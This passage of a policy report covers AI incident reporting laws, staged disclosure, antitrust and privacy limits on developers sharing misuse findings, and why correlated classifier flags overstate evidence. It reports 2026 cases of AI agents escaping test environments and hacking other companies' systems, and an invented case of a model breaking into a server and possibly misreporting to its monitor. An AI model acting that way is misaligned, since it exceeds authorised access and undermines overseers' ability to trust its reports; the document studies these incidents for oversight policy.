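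None of the four requires a person to check a machine-generated finding before the developer reports it. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for a description of the evidence and eventually for a root cause.

Developers still have a legal reason to check findings before reporting them. The state laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that reported an alert as fact when no one had read it would find it hard to argue that this was reasonable.

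Most findings that developers handle don't have to be reported under any of these rules. Nobody came to harm in the invented virus case, so the investigator's employer would have no duty to report it. The same is true of a jailbreak that nobody has used to cause serious harm. When individual users make threats, as in the Tumbler Ridge case, the company normally uses its own criteria to decide whether to tell the police.

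State officials can receive model assessments even when no incident has occurred. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send them a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developers' internal use of their models. The laws don't require the summary to include a model judge's error rates. If a developer rates a risk as "very low" on weak evidence, as METR thought Anthropic had, officials may see the rating without learning that the evidence is weak.

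### The 2026 testing incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Days later, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

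A break-in of this kind is easier to confirm than most misuse findings, because the developer can compare its own logs with the access records of the organisation whose system the model entered, and neither party has to guess what a user intended. Explaining why the model broke in takes longer. METR and Redwood needed six days to investigate the Hugging Face case.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to Commission officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. This doesn't show how quickly they reported, because a company can know about an incident for weeks before publishing it. The officials expected more information from both companies and had not yet decided whether to follow up formally.

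By mid-October, the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they disclosed voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents at all. OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*). There are at least two reasons for doubt. The Act excludes testing before a model goes on the market unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions, and one could argue either way about whether a test that reaches another company's servers meets that condition. The Act also defines serious incidents by the harm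 they cause, and a break-in may not cause serious harm.

However, the code applies throughout a model's life and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Until a court or the Commission settles whether a report is required, filing one is safer. According to act legal, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

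The state definitions fit these incidents even less well. The public accounts don't suggest that anyone was hurt or killed, or that the damage approached $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of critical safety incident could apply. It requires the model to have deceived its own developer. A model that broke into another company's servers and accurately recorded everything it did would probably not qualify.

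This is a serious gap, since a state would want to hear early about a model breaking into a stranger's computer. Legislators could close it by also requiring a report whenever a developer's model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system. This would cover the 2026 break-ins but not a model's failed attempts to leave a test.

### When the deadline comes before the explanation

Under the New York and Illinois laws, a developer will often have to report an incident before it knows the cause. A 72-hour deadline would have passed halfway through the Hugging Face investigation if it had begun as soon as OpenAI learned of the incident.

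The Frontier Model Forum's objection to deadlines that assume a finished analysis applies less to these two laws, because they don't require a report to state the cause. A report needs only a date, a reason why the event qualifies and a short plain description. The EU code requires more in the first report, including the chain of events, but only to the best of the developer's knowledge. The developer records which information is missing.

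The start of the 72 hours is less clear. Under the current text, the clock starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. New York's governor described only the first of these starting points in a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The second prevents a company from postponing its deadline by postponing its decision.

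An alert from monitoring software may not be enough to support a reasonable belief. Suppose only 5% of a monitor's alerts about deceptive behaviour are correct, and an engineer who reads the logs is as accurate as the investigators in the running example (a likelihood ratio of 18). If the engineer confirms an alert, the probability that it is correct rises to about 49%, and if a second engineer independently confirms it, to about 94%.

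The laws don't specify what probability makes a belief reasonable. A developer that waited for a 94% probability could easily miss the deadline, and an even chance that a model is deceiving its developer is serious enough to report. In its first notice, the developer can state that one person has confirmed the alert and a second review is under way.

A company could still delay its reporting deadline by leaving alerts unread. To prevent this, it should set a time limit for reading serious alerts and record when the software raised each one, when a person opened it and when that person reached a conclusion. A regulator could then see whether the company had been slow to investigate or had found the case difficult.

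### A staged report under two laws

Reporting in stages lets a developer meet a short deadline without overstating what it knows. The first notice describes what happened, separates findings a person has checked from those only software has made, and lists what is still unknown. Updates add evidence and correct mistakes. The final report explains the cause and the remedy. If a claim turns out to be wrong, the developer explicitly withdraws it and explains why.

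In this invented case, a model takes a cybersecurity test in March 2027. It appears to enter another company's server and then give the developer's monitoring software a false account of what it did. The developer follows the EU code and treats the break-in as a serious cybersecurity breach.

| Date | What the developer knows | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 1, 9:00 | The monitor has raised an alert, which nobody has read | No report yet | No report yet |
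| March 1, 15:00 | An engineer finds evidence of the break-in and the deception | The 72 hours begin | The five days begin |
| Thursday, March 4, 12:00 | The other company confirms the break-in; the cause is unknown | First notice, three hours before the deadline | First report, two days before the deadline |
| March 18 | The engineer's log was incomplete, and the model had described its actions accurately | Amended report withdraws the deception claim | Early update withdraws the deception claim |
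| April 1 | A setting in the test software had left a connection to the internet open | Nothing further required | Update due, four weeks after the first report |
| April 9 | The developer has closed the connection and checked its other tests | Nothing further required | Incident resolved |
| June 8 | The developer has finished its analysis | Nothing further required | Final report due, 60 days after resolution |

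The alleged deception made this event reportable in New York, so once the developer withdraws that claim, it probably has nothing left to report there. But the break-in was real, so the developer continues with the EU report.

Correcting a report later is much easier if the first notice lists the break-in and the deception as separate claims. A developer that had reported only that its model "went rogue" would have to withdraw the whole statement, including the part that was true, or leave the false part on file.

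None of the four sets of rules describes how to withdraw a report. The state laws allow a developer to file an amended report but don't require it, even if the developer discovers that the original was wrong. The EU's reporting template has no field showing whether a report is the first, an update or the final one, although act legal says one would expect it to. The developer can state this at the top of the report, along with the case number and the date of the version it replaces.

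The developer should also keep the evidence. Signatories of the EU code must keep their documentation for at least five years, and act legal points out that signs of a developing incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. In the example, the developer could correct its mistake only because a complete copy of the log still existed.

### What officials may pass on or publish

A company that reports to a state can't assume that its competitors will receive a warning.

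| | Who may receive a report from the authority | First public summary of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Due January 1, 2027 |
| New York | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Due January 1, 2028 |
| Illinois | General Assembly, governor, federal government, state agencies | Due January 1, 2029 |

None of these lists includes other AI developers. The annual summaries go to the governor and legislators. They must be anonymous, combine information from several incidents, and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Other developers would learn only what a summary contains. An incident that a developer reports in Illinois in January 2027 might not appear in a summary for two years.

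The reporting sections do not prevent a developer from publishing its own account or warning others directly. After an incident like those of 2026, a developer should tell other developers as soon as it understands enough to help them, because they may be running similar tests with the same weakness.

Mistakes are also harder to correct once a notice has been passed on. In the invented case, New York's office might have sent the first notice to the attorney general or a federal agency before March 18. The law doesn't require the office to send the amended notice to the same recipients. The developer should therefore ask the office who has received the first notice and request that it send them the amended one.

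California and Illinois tell officials to strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security before passing on a report. In New York, officials may consider these risks but don't have to. None of the three laws requires officials to consider whether a person has confirmed the finding. So a federal agency could receive an early suspicion without knowing how uncertain it was, which is another reason to state the uncertainty in the report's first lines.

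### Should reporting be compulsory?

California's legislature found voluntary disclosure inadequate because not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail, and because the government needs timely reports to monitor and respond to new dangers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* gives nearly the same reasons.

Voluntary reporting is also least reliable for the incidents the public most needs to know about, because companies have the strongest reason to keep quiet about embarrassing ones. An official who receives reports from every developer can see patterns that a single company would miss. Three companies might each treat a model's escape from a test as an isolated mistake, but an official who received all three reports within two months would suspect a common problem. OpenAI and Anthropic did come forward in 2026, but the AI Office found their voluntary documents inadequate,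 which is fairly good evidence that officials need the power to demand more.

The case against mandatory reporting is strongest when the duty is broad. The Frontier Model Forum warns that loose definitions would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones, and that companies would interpret the definitions differently, so officials couldn't compare their reports. In the running example, a law that required developers to report every classifier flag would produce about 10,100 reports from one developer's 10 million conversations, and 95 of them would concern real harm. At half an hour per report, nearly three officials would need a full year to read them all.

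Some definitions of an incident are very broad. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents as events that caused or could have caused harm. That definition is sensible for research or voluntary information sharing, but if it were used to trigger fines, it could cover almost any successful jailbreak.

The Forum also warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing can trigger a legal duty to report. The current state laws mostly avoid this problem. They require a developer to report incidents involving its own models, and the deadline depends on what the developer knows, whether or not it has told anyone else. Sharing a finding with competitors therefore creates no new duty for the sender, and normally none for the recipients.

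The exception is a finding about the recipient's own model. If Anthropic tested an OpenAI model and sent OpenAI convincing evidence of a critical safety incident, the evidence could start OpenAI's 72-hour reporting period. A company might then prefer not to let competitors test its models. But it would be worse to let a developer withhold evidence of a critical safety incident because a competitor found it.

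On balance, it is better to combine a narrow duty to report within a short deadline with voluntary sharing of near-misses than to rely on either alone. The state laws roughly do this, although they define an incident too narrowly to cover the break-ins of 2026.

The fines are modest relative to the size of the companies that face them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Both states require all frontier developers to report, but these fines apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

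### Outside auditors

An incident report covers only what the developer noticed and judged serious enough to report. An auditor with access to internal records can look for what the report leaves out.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, these developers must hire an auditor every year. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, under security rules that the developer sets. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

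The audit tests whether the developer complies with the law's section on safety frameworks, which are published plans for managing catastrophic risk. These plans must cover how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor could reasonably examine how staff handle alerts, but the law doesn't specifically require error rates for classifiers or model judges.

An auditor could check these rates without much extra work. Reading 300 random flags would give the auditor, like the developer, a useful estimate of precision. The auditor could also test whether the company reports what it should by reading a random sample of suspected incidents that staff closed without a report. If the auditor read 100 and agreed with every decision, it could say with 95% confidence that less than about 3% of all incidents closed this way were closed wrongly.

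The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, under which large developers would report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. The centre would license outside auditors, and a developer would have to report any potential hazard the auditors found. Patrick Hedger of the industry group NetChoice objected that the audits could expose trade secrets and private records. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen said the rules would be "just words on paper" without enough federal staff to enforce them.

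The bill would also block states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. The Washington Examiner reported that the bill would not override the Illinois law.

### The White House accord and the planned standards body

For now, federal policy relies on promises. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino describes its four layers:

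1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and prevent them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

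The accord addresses the right problem, since three of the six companies had disclosed testing incidents. But under these four layers, the auditor reports its findings to the company's own board. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Auditors they hire before those standards exist may have no common measure to test against.

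Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which could help fill that gap. A common standard could specify, for example, how many cases people must check before a developer publishes an error rate, or how soon a person must read a serious alert.

FINRA, the body's reported model, has powers that a voluntary group would lack. Most American securities brokers that deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The three AI companies plan to operate without government oversight, according to The Information. Unless their body can inspect members' records and penalise those that conceal incidents, a developer could ignore its standards or leave when they become inconvenient.

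## Legal limits on sharing

Some laws require developers to report findings, while others restrict what they may share and with whom. These restrictions depend largely on whether the finding identifies someone. In the invented virus case, the developer could send a competitor an account record containing encoded email addresses, payment identifiers, summaries of refused requests and some of the user's messages. It could also send a technique record, which explains how to get a biology question past the classifier and names nobody.

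### When an exchange between competitors is illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually apply one of two standards, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). They treat blatantly anticompetitive agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies can't defend them by pointing to benefits. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

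Competitors can get into legal trouble by exchanging information even if they never discuss prices. Suppose two developers tell each other when they plan to release their next models. Each would normally hurry in case the other released first. Once they know that neither plans to release before June, both can slow down, and their customers wait longer for a better product.

A jailbreak template doesn't have this effect, because it helps the recipient fix a weakness without revealing the sender's plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* similarly separates technical threat information from discussions of capabilities, release timing or training investment. The ratings below are rough because courts look closely at the facts of each arrangement.

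| Exchange | Risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack pattern, such as a jailbreak template | Low | It contains no prices, customers or plans |
| Account details, with each recipient deciding what to do | Fairly low | It identifies a customer, but nobody agrees how to treat that customer |
| Test results for an unreleased model | Moderate | They may reveal the model's abilities and likely release date |
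| Agreement that no member will serve a named customer | High | It is a joint refusal to deal, or boycott |
| Agreement to delay a release | High | It restricts output |

If six developers agreed to refuse the reseller in the virus case, the reseller could sue them for shutting a cheaper supplier out of the market. Plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses. If each developer checks its own records and decides separately, there is no agreement to challenge. But courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, and six bans within an hour of one message would look suspicious, so each company should record the evidence and reasons for its own decision.

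An agreement to delay is harder to defend. Felstead thinks that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could easily see it as a restriction on output. Schnabel and Crane write that public safety arguments don't fare well even under the rule of reason.

Whether competition law allows AI companies to agree to slow development became a practical question on September 12, 2026, when Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow work on its most capable models. Sam Altman and Elon Musk joined the call the same day, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Any of their companies could slow down alone without breaking competition law. EU law, like US law, bans anticompetitive agreements, so a US exemption wouldn't fully protect companies that also sell in Europe.

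### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

In 2000, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued guidelines on how they judged collaborations between competitors. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying they were outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

In February 2026, the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on possible new guidance. They later extended the deadline from April 24 to May 21, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment on Guidance* (2026). They had issued no replacement guidance by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September, the Justice Department was reportedly still considering guidance on AI safety.

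Restoring the old guidelines would give the largest developers limited help. The guidelines' general "safety zone" covered companies with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together almost certainly have more. Guidance that named specific kinds of information companies can safely share, such as jailbreaks and indicators of an attack, would be more useful.

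A company can also ask the Justice Department for its view of a specific plan. Schnabel and Crane object that this often takes months, which is too slow to help during a live attack. It could still work for a standing arrangement such as the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement, because the department would have to review the rules only once.

### What the 2026 bill would allow

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill to exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers six risks:

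- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or an entity they control, steals, distils or weaponises AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone to develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
- AI seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.
- People substantially lose the ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
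- AI improves itself in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these.
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The bill covers the potential for these harms, so both records in the virus case could qualify even if the work turned out to be vaccine research. Records of a fraud gang using a chatbot to translate messages, or of a lone user threatening to shoot someone, probably wouldn't qualify.

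The bill would require companies to share in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, meaning that no more than an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. This test could be hard to meet when sharing findings about distillation, because a developer may want to protect its revenue as well as national security.

A recipient would get the exemption only if it used the information for a covered security purpose and had reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it could let its investigators see the account record but keep the customer details from its sales staff. A company that trained its next product on the information might have to show that the training was for security.

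If someone sued, the companies would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that both were more likely than not. Records made at the time would be very important evidence. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop the cooperation if the companies failed to prove their defence, or if their actions were reasonably likely to increase the covered risks overall.

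Competitors could also agree to delay or limit the development, release or use of AI. Unlike sharing a finding, this would require them to first notify the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in writing, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the public couldn't obtain the notice through a freedom of information request.

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes an explicit prohibition on price fixing, boycotts and similar conduct. In the bill's text, that clause applies only to sharing information and assistance, not to agreed delays or limits. The exclusive-purpose test would still rule out a price cartel. But six developers that wanted to refuse a dangerous customer might argue that they were limiting the "use" of AI, and give notice of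 the refusal instead of calling it a boycott. Congress should settle whether the bill allows this before passing it.

### No accuracy standard

The bill sets no accuracy standard for what companies share. Companies wouldn't have to measure the classifier's precision, have a person read the evidence, or correct a finding that turned out to be wrong. If a developer honestly believed that an unreviewed score of 0.93 indicated a biological weapon, it could send the score to five competitors and keep its exemption.

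There is a reasonable case for this. Antitrust law protects competition, and a mistaken warning about a jailbreak doesn't harm competition much. A fixed threshold, such as 90% precision, would also stop companies from sharing early warnings that recipients could check for themselves. But a person can lose access to several services because of a finding about them. The bill could at least require the sender to state whether anyone has read the evidence, which would add one line to the record.

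### Does sharing need an exemption?

Supporters argue that legal uncertainty alone is enough to stop useful exchanges. Schnabel and Crane write that a company's lawyers can't quickly tell a researcher which calls to a competitor are legally safe, and that startups can afford less legal advice. They quote the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, who testified that antitrust concerns had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. Agency guidance wouldn't fully solve the problem, because private plaintiffs and states could still sue.

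Much of this evidence comes from supporters of the bill. Schnabel and Crane helped develop it, and Google, a likely beneficiary, backs it. Companies also have commercial reasons not to help their competitors, and legal risk is a convenient explanation for not sharing. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver.

Current and former officials are sceptical too. Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use the combination to keep out smaller ones. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, thinks the existing framework is adequate and offered to meet any frontier lab that has a concern. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies also fear that a waiver would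 strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

*The "Safety" Cartel* explains how this could happen without a secret deal. A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether and when a competitor's model passes it.

That worry is much stronger for joint standards and agreed delays than for sharing findings. Three developers that warned each other about a jailbreak would gain little power over a startup, especially if they warned the startup too. But if the three agreed that no model above a certain capability should be released until 2028, they could protect their existing products for a year or more. Congress could pass the part on sharing findings now and treat delays separately, requiring government approval instead of only notice.

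The bill doesn't appear to have become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow AI exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year, but it isn't clear whether the exemption survived later negotiations. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The defence bill was unfinished in early December, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

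### The cybersecurity law behind the bill

The sponsors modelled their bill on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015). In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC had announced that antitrust law shouldn't prevent legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. Companies remained uncertain, and Congress passed the Act the following year.

The Act lets companies exchange cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with each other and with the government. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists the Act's protections for companies that share, which cover antitrust liability, other lawsuits over sharing, and public disclosure laws. Under the statute, companies must first remove any personal information they know is not directly related to the threat, so they can leave in an attacker's email address.

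The Act doesn't specifically address AI. A jailbreak that hackers use to get malware could arguably count as a method of defeating a security control. Both records in the virus case fit poorly, because a biological threat is not a cyber threat. The Act's definition of a cyber threat also excludes conduct that only breaches consumer terms of service, which is all that many banned accounts did.

Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat intelligence, told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he wants Congress to add newer threats such as distillation (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

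When the 2015 Act covers a threat, it gives companies broader protection than the 2026 bill would. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) points out that the Act applies "notwithstanding any other provisions of law", which reassures companies about many kinds of lawsuit. The 2026 bill would change only antitrust law, so even if Congress passed it, the developer in the virus case would still have to comply with privacy and defamation law when naming an account to a competitor.

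Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year term. It expired on September 30, 2025, and companies went six weeks without its protections, according to CNAS's *The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026). It lapsed again at the end of January 2026. A law signed on February 3 renewed it until September 30, 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date.

Congress then renewed the Act again before it could lapse. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) gives the new expiry date as December 11, 2026. As of early December, the White House was preparing for another temporary funding bill, to run until March 31, which could extend the Act as earlier ones did.

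Industry groups want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has refused to allow a long renewal unless Congress also bans the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

During the 2025 lapse, sharing slowed but didn't collapse. CNAS reports that companies consulted lawyers more often and some were less willing to share with the government. Daniel saw little change among companies that already shared, but thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new groups from starting. AI developers are only beginning to exchange findings, so they may be more like the new groups.

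### Privacy law in the United States

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits companies that provide communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of users' messages. Contents include any information about a message's substance or meaning, so a summary counts too. A company may give account details, including a user's email address or payment information, to another company, but it needs an exception or a legal demand, such as a subpoena, before giving them to a US government agency.

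Congress wrote the Act long before chatbots existed. A developer could argue that it takes part in its users' conversations with its model rather than just carrying them, and a participant may disclose its own correspondence. If a court disagreed, the developer would need an exception before sending any messages to a competitor. One exception covers disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own rights or property, which fits an attack on the developer's own service better than a danger to someone else's. Another covers disclosures made with consent, so a developer that intends to share conversations should clearly tell its users.

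A company may give messages and account details to a US government agency if the company believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This emergency exception applies even if the belief turns out to be wrong. It doesn't cover warnings to another developer.

The emergency exception clearly fits a user who names a school and says the attack is tomorrow. It fits less well when an attack might be months away, as in the Tumbler Ridge case. OpenAI no longer requires a stated time for the attack before it refers a user to the police, so it may need another legal basis for some referrals. The Act's definition of government agencies covers only American ones, so a company that wants to warn foreign police may find it safer to go through the FBI.

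### Personal data and automated decisions in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also applies to American developers that offer services to people in the EU. It covers any information about an identifiable person, including an encoded email address shared so that the recipient can find the matching account.

A developer would probably justify sharing on the basis of its legitimate interest in preventing misuse. It would have to show that this interest outweighs the user's interests, and send no more data than necessary. The rules are stricter for data about health, political opinions and criminal offences. An allegation that someone tried to build a weapon might count as offence data, which a company can process only if EU or national law authorises it.

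Unlike the American bill, the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. Companies must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay. A recipient must also normally tell the user within a month that it has the data, unless this would seriously undermine the purpose of processing it, as it might during an investigation.

The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automatically calculated score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a developer that sent competitors an automatically generated misuse score for a user could be responsible for an automated decision if the competitors banned the user mainly because of that score.

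A token human check may not be enough. In 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts over suspected fraud was little more than symbolic. An investigator's review could be just as symbolic if they approve every ban the software proposes.

### When a wrongly named user sues

In the United States, a user can sue for defamation if a developer carelessly makes a false and damaging statement of fact about them to even one outsider. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that a Vermont builder had filed for bankruptcy. An employee had confused the builder with one of its former workers, and nobody checked. A jury awarded $350,000, and the US Supreme Court upheld the award in 1985. A developer that sends an unchecked accusation to the Forum's five other members would make much the same mistake.

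Most states give some protection to honest statements between companies with a common interest, such as stopping the same attacker. The sender usually loses this protection if it knew the statement was false, recklessly ignored doubts, or told people who had no need to know. The sender therefore helps itself as well as the user when it includes the evidence against a finding and limits who receives the finding. It is also much easier to defend a statement that an account sent four specific requests than a claim that its user is building a weapon.

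A contract claim is often weaker, because consumer terms usually let the developer close accounts and limit its liability. Business customers may have negotiated confidentiality clauses, which the developer should check before sharing anything about them. If another company closes a user's account because of the finding, the user might also sue the developer that shared it for interfering with their contract with that company, though accuracy is normally a good defence.

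For the two records in the virus case, the rules lead to very different results.

| Rule | Account record | Technique record |
|---|---|---|
| US limits on disclosing messages | Identifiers can go to the competitor; messages and summaries may need consent or another exception | No obstacle if it contains no user's messages |
| US emergency exception | Available for a US agency if lives are in danger; unlikely here, since the user's intent is unclear | Not needed |
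| EU personal data | Needs a legal basis, accurate data and no unnecessary detail | Normally outside the law |
| EU automated decisions | The recipient should investigate before any ban | Relevant only if the recipient's software bans users who match the technique |
| Defamation | Possible if the record wrongly links someone to the requests | Very unlikely, because it identifies nobody |
| Contract | Depends on the user's terms and any confidentiality clause | A problem only if it reveals a business customer's confidential material |

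The developer can reduce the risk of sharing the account record by doing it in two steps. It first sends only the encoded identifiers and asks whether the competitor has a match. If the competitor finds one, the developer's lawyers can decide which messages the competitor needs and whether an exception covers them. Otherwise, the competitor never needs to see what the user wrote.

For the technique record, the developer's staff should write a new prompt that uses the same trick as the user's jailbreak, check that it works, and send that instead of copying the jailbreak from the user's conversation.

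## Acting on a received finding and correcting a wrong one

Suppose the competitor in the virus case receives the encoded identifiers and finds a matching account. It has good reason to look at that account, but no evidence yet of misuse on its own service. An investigator there can handle the finding in five steps.

1. Check the source and the age. She finds out which company made the finding, whether anyone has confirmed it since, and whether the record has expired or the sender has replaced it.
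2. Match the identity. A verified email address is fairly strong evidence that two accounts belong to the same person. An internet address or payment card that many people share is weak evidence.
3. Look for evidence in her own company's records. She reads the account's conversations from around the dates in the record and looks for the requests that the first model refused.
4. Decide under her own company's rules, not the sender's.
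5. Report the outcome to the sender as confirmed, contradicted, no match or unclear. "No match" needs its own category, because a user who has no account with her company may still have misused the sender's model.

The recipient can match a finding to the wrong account even if the sender described everything correctly. If an identifier matches one unrelated account in a million, a service with 100 million accounts will find about 100 false matches. Requiring a second identifier removes most of them, unless the two identifiers tend to occur together, as an internet address and a payment card do in a shared laboratory.

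### How much a second opinion adds

In the running example, a conversation that both the classifier and the second check have flagged is about 30% likely to be harmful. Suppose a developer shares 1,000 such findings before anyone has read them, and 300 are right and 700 are wrong. A second developer's tool then examines the same users and flags 90% of the real cases and 2% of the harmless ones.

| Second developer's flag | Right findings flagged | Wrong findings flagged | Chance that a flagged finding is right |
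|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 270 | 14 | 95% |
| Repeats half of the first tool's mistakes | 270 | 350 | 44% |
| Copied from the first | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A second company's flag on an account turns a weak lead into a strong finding if that company reached it independently, but adds nothing if it was copied from the first. Someone who sees only that both companies flagged the account can't tell which happened.

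If the second tool examines a user independently and doesn't flag them, the chance that the finding is right falls from 30% to about 4%. The 4% figure assumes that any misuse would also show up on the second service. But a user might do harm with one company's model and only ordinary work with another's, so a clean record at the second company doesn't always mean the first company's finding is wrong.

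### Why copied flags look independent

The simplest cause is circular reporting. Developer A tells developer B about an account. B blocks the account and mentions it in a threat report without naming A as the source. A's staff later read the report and take it as confirmation, although nobody has checked the account since A first flagged it.

A company can copy another's findings through its training data without noticing. If B trains its classifier on A's findings, the classifier will probably flag the same accounts, and B's log will list those flags as coming from B's own tool. This could easily happen among the Frontier Model Forum's members, who may generate training data from shared findings to fix safety gaps. B can avoid this by keeping a version of the classifier trained before the finding arrived and using it for the check.

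Antivirus companies have had the same problem. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes an experiment that the Russian company Kaspersky publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products, that Kaspersky had detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared the files dangerous. Kaspersky's own account in SecurityWeek mentions 20 files but makes the same complaint, that companies block files only because other companies do.

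Kaspersky's rival Dr.Web sent slightly altered clean files to a testing laboratory and told it they were clean. Seven products flagged the files at first, and a week later half of the products did.

Copying a competitor's verdict can be reasonable, because no antivirus company can analyse every new file and trusting a reputable competitor leaves more time for files that nobody has examined. That may justify blocking a file for a while, but it doesn't justify counting the block as a second opinion. One practical remedy is to treat matching labels from related antivirus products as a single vote, as the malware-labelling tool in *ClarAVy* (2025) does.

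Separate tools can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

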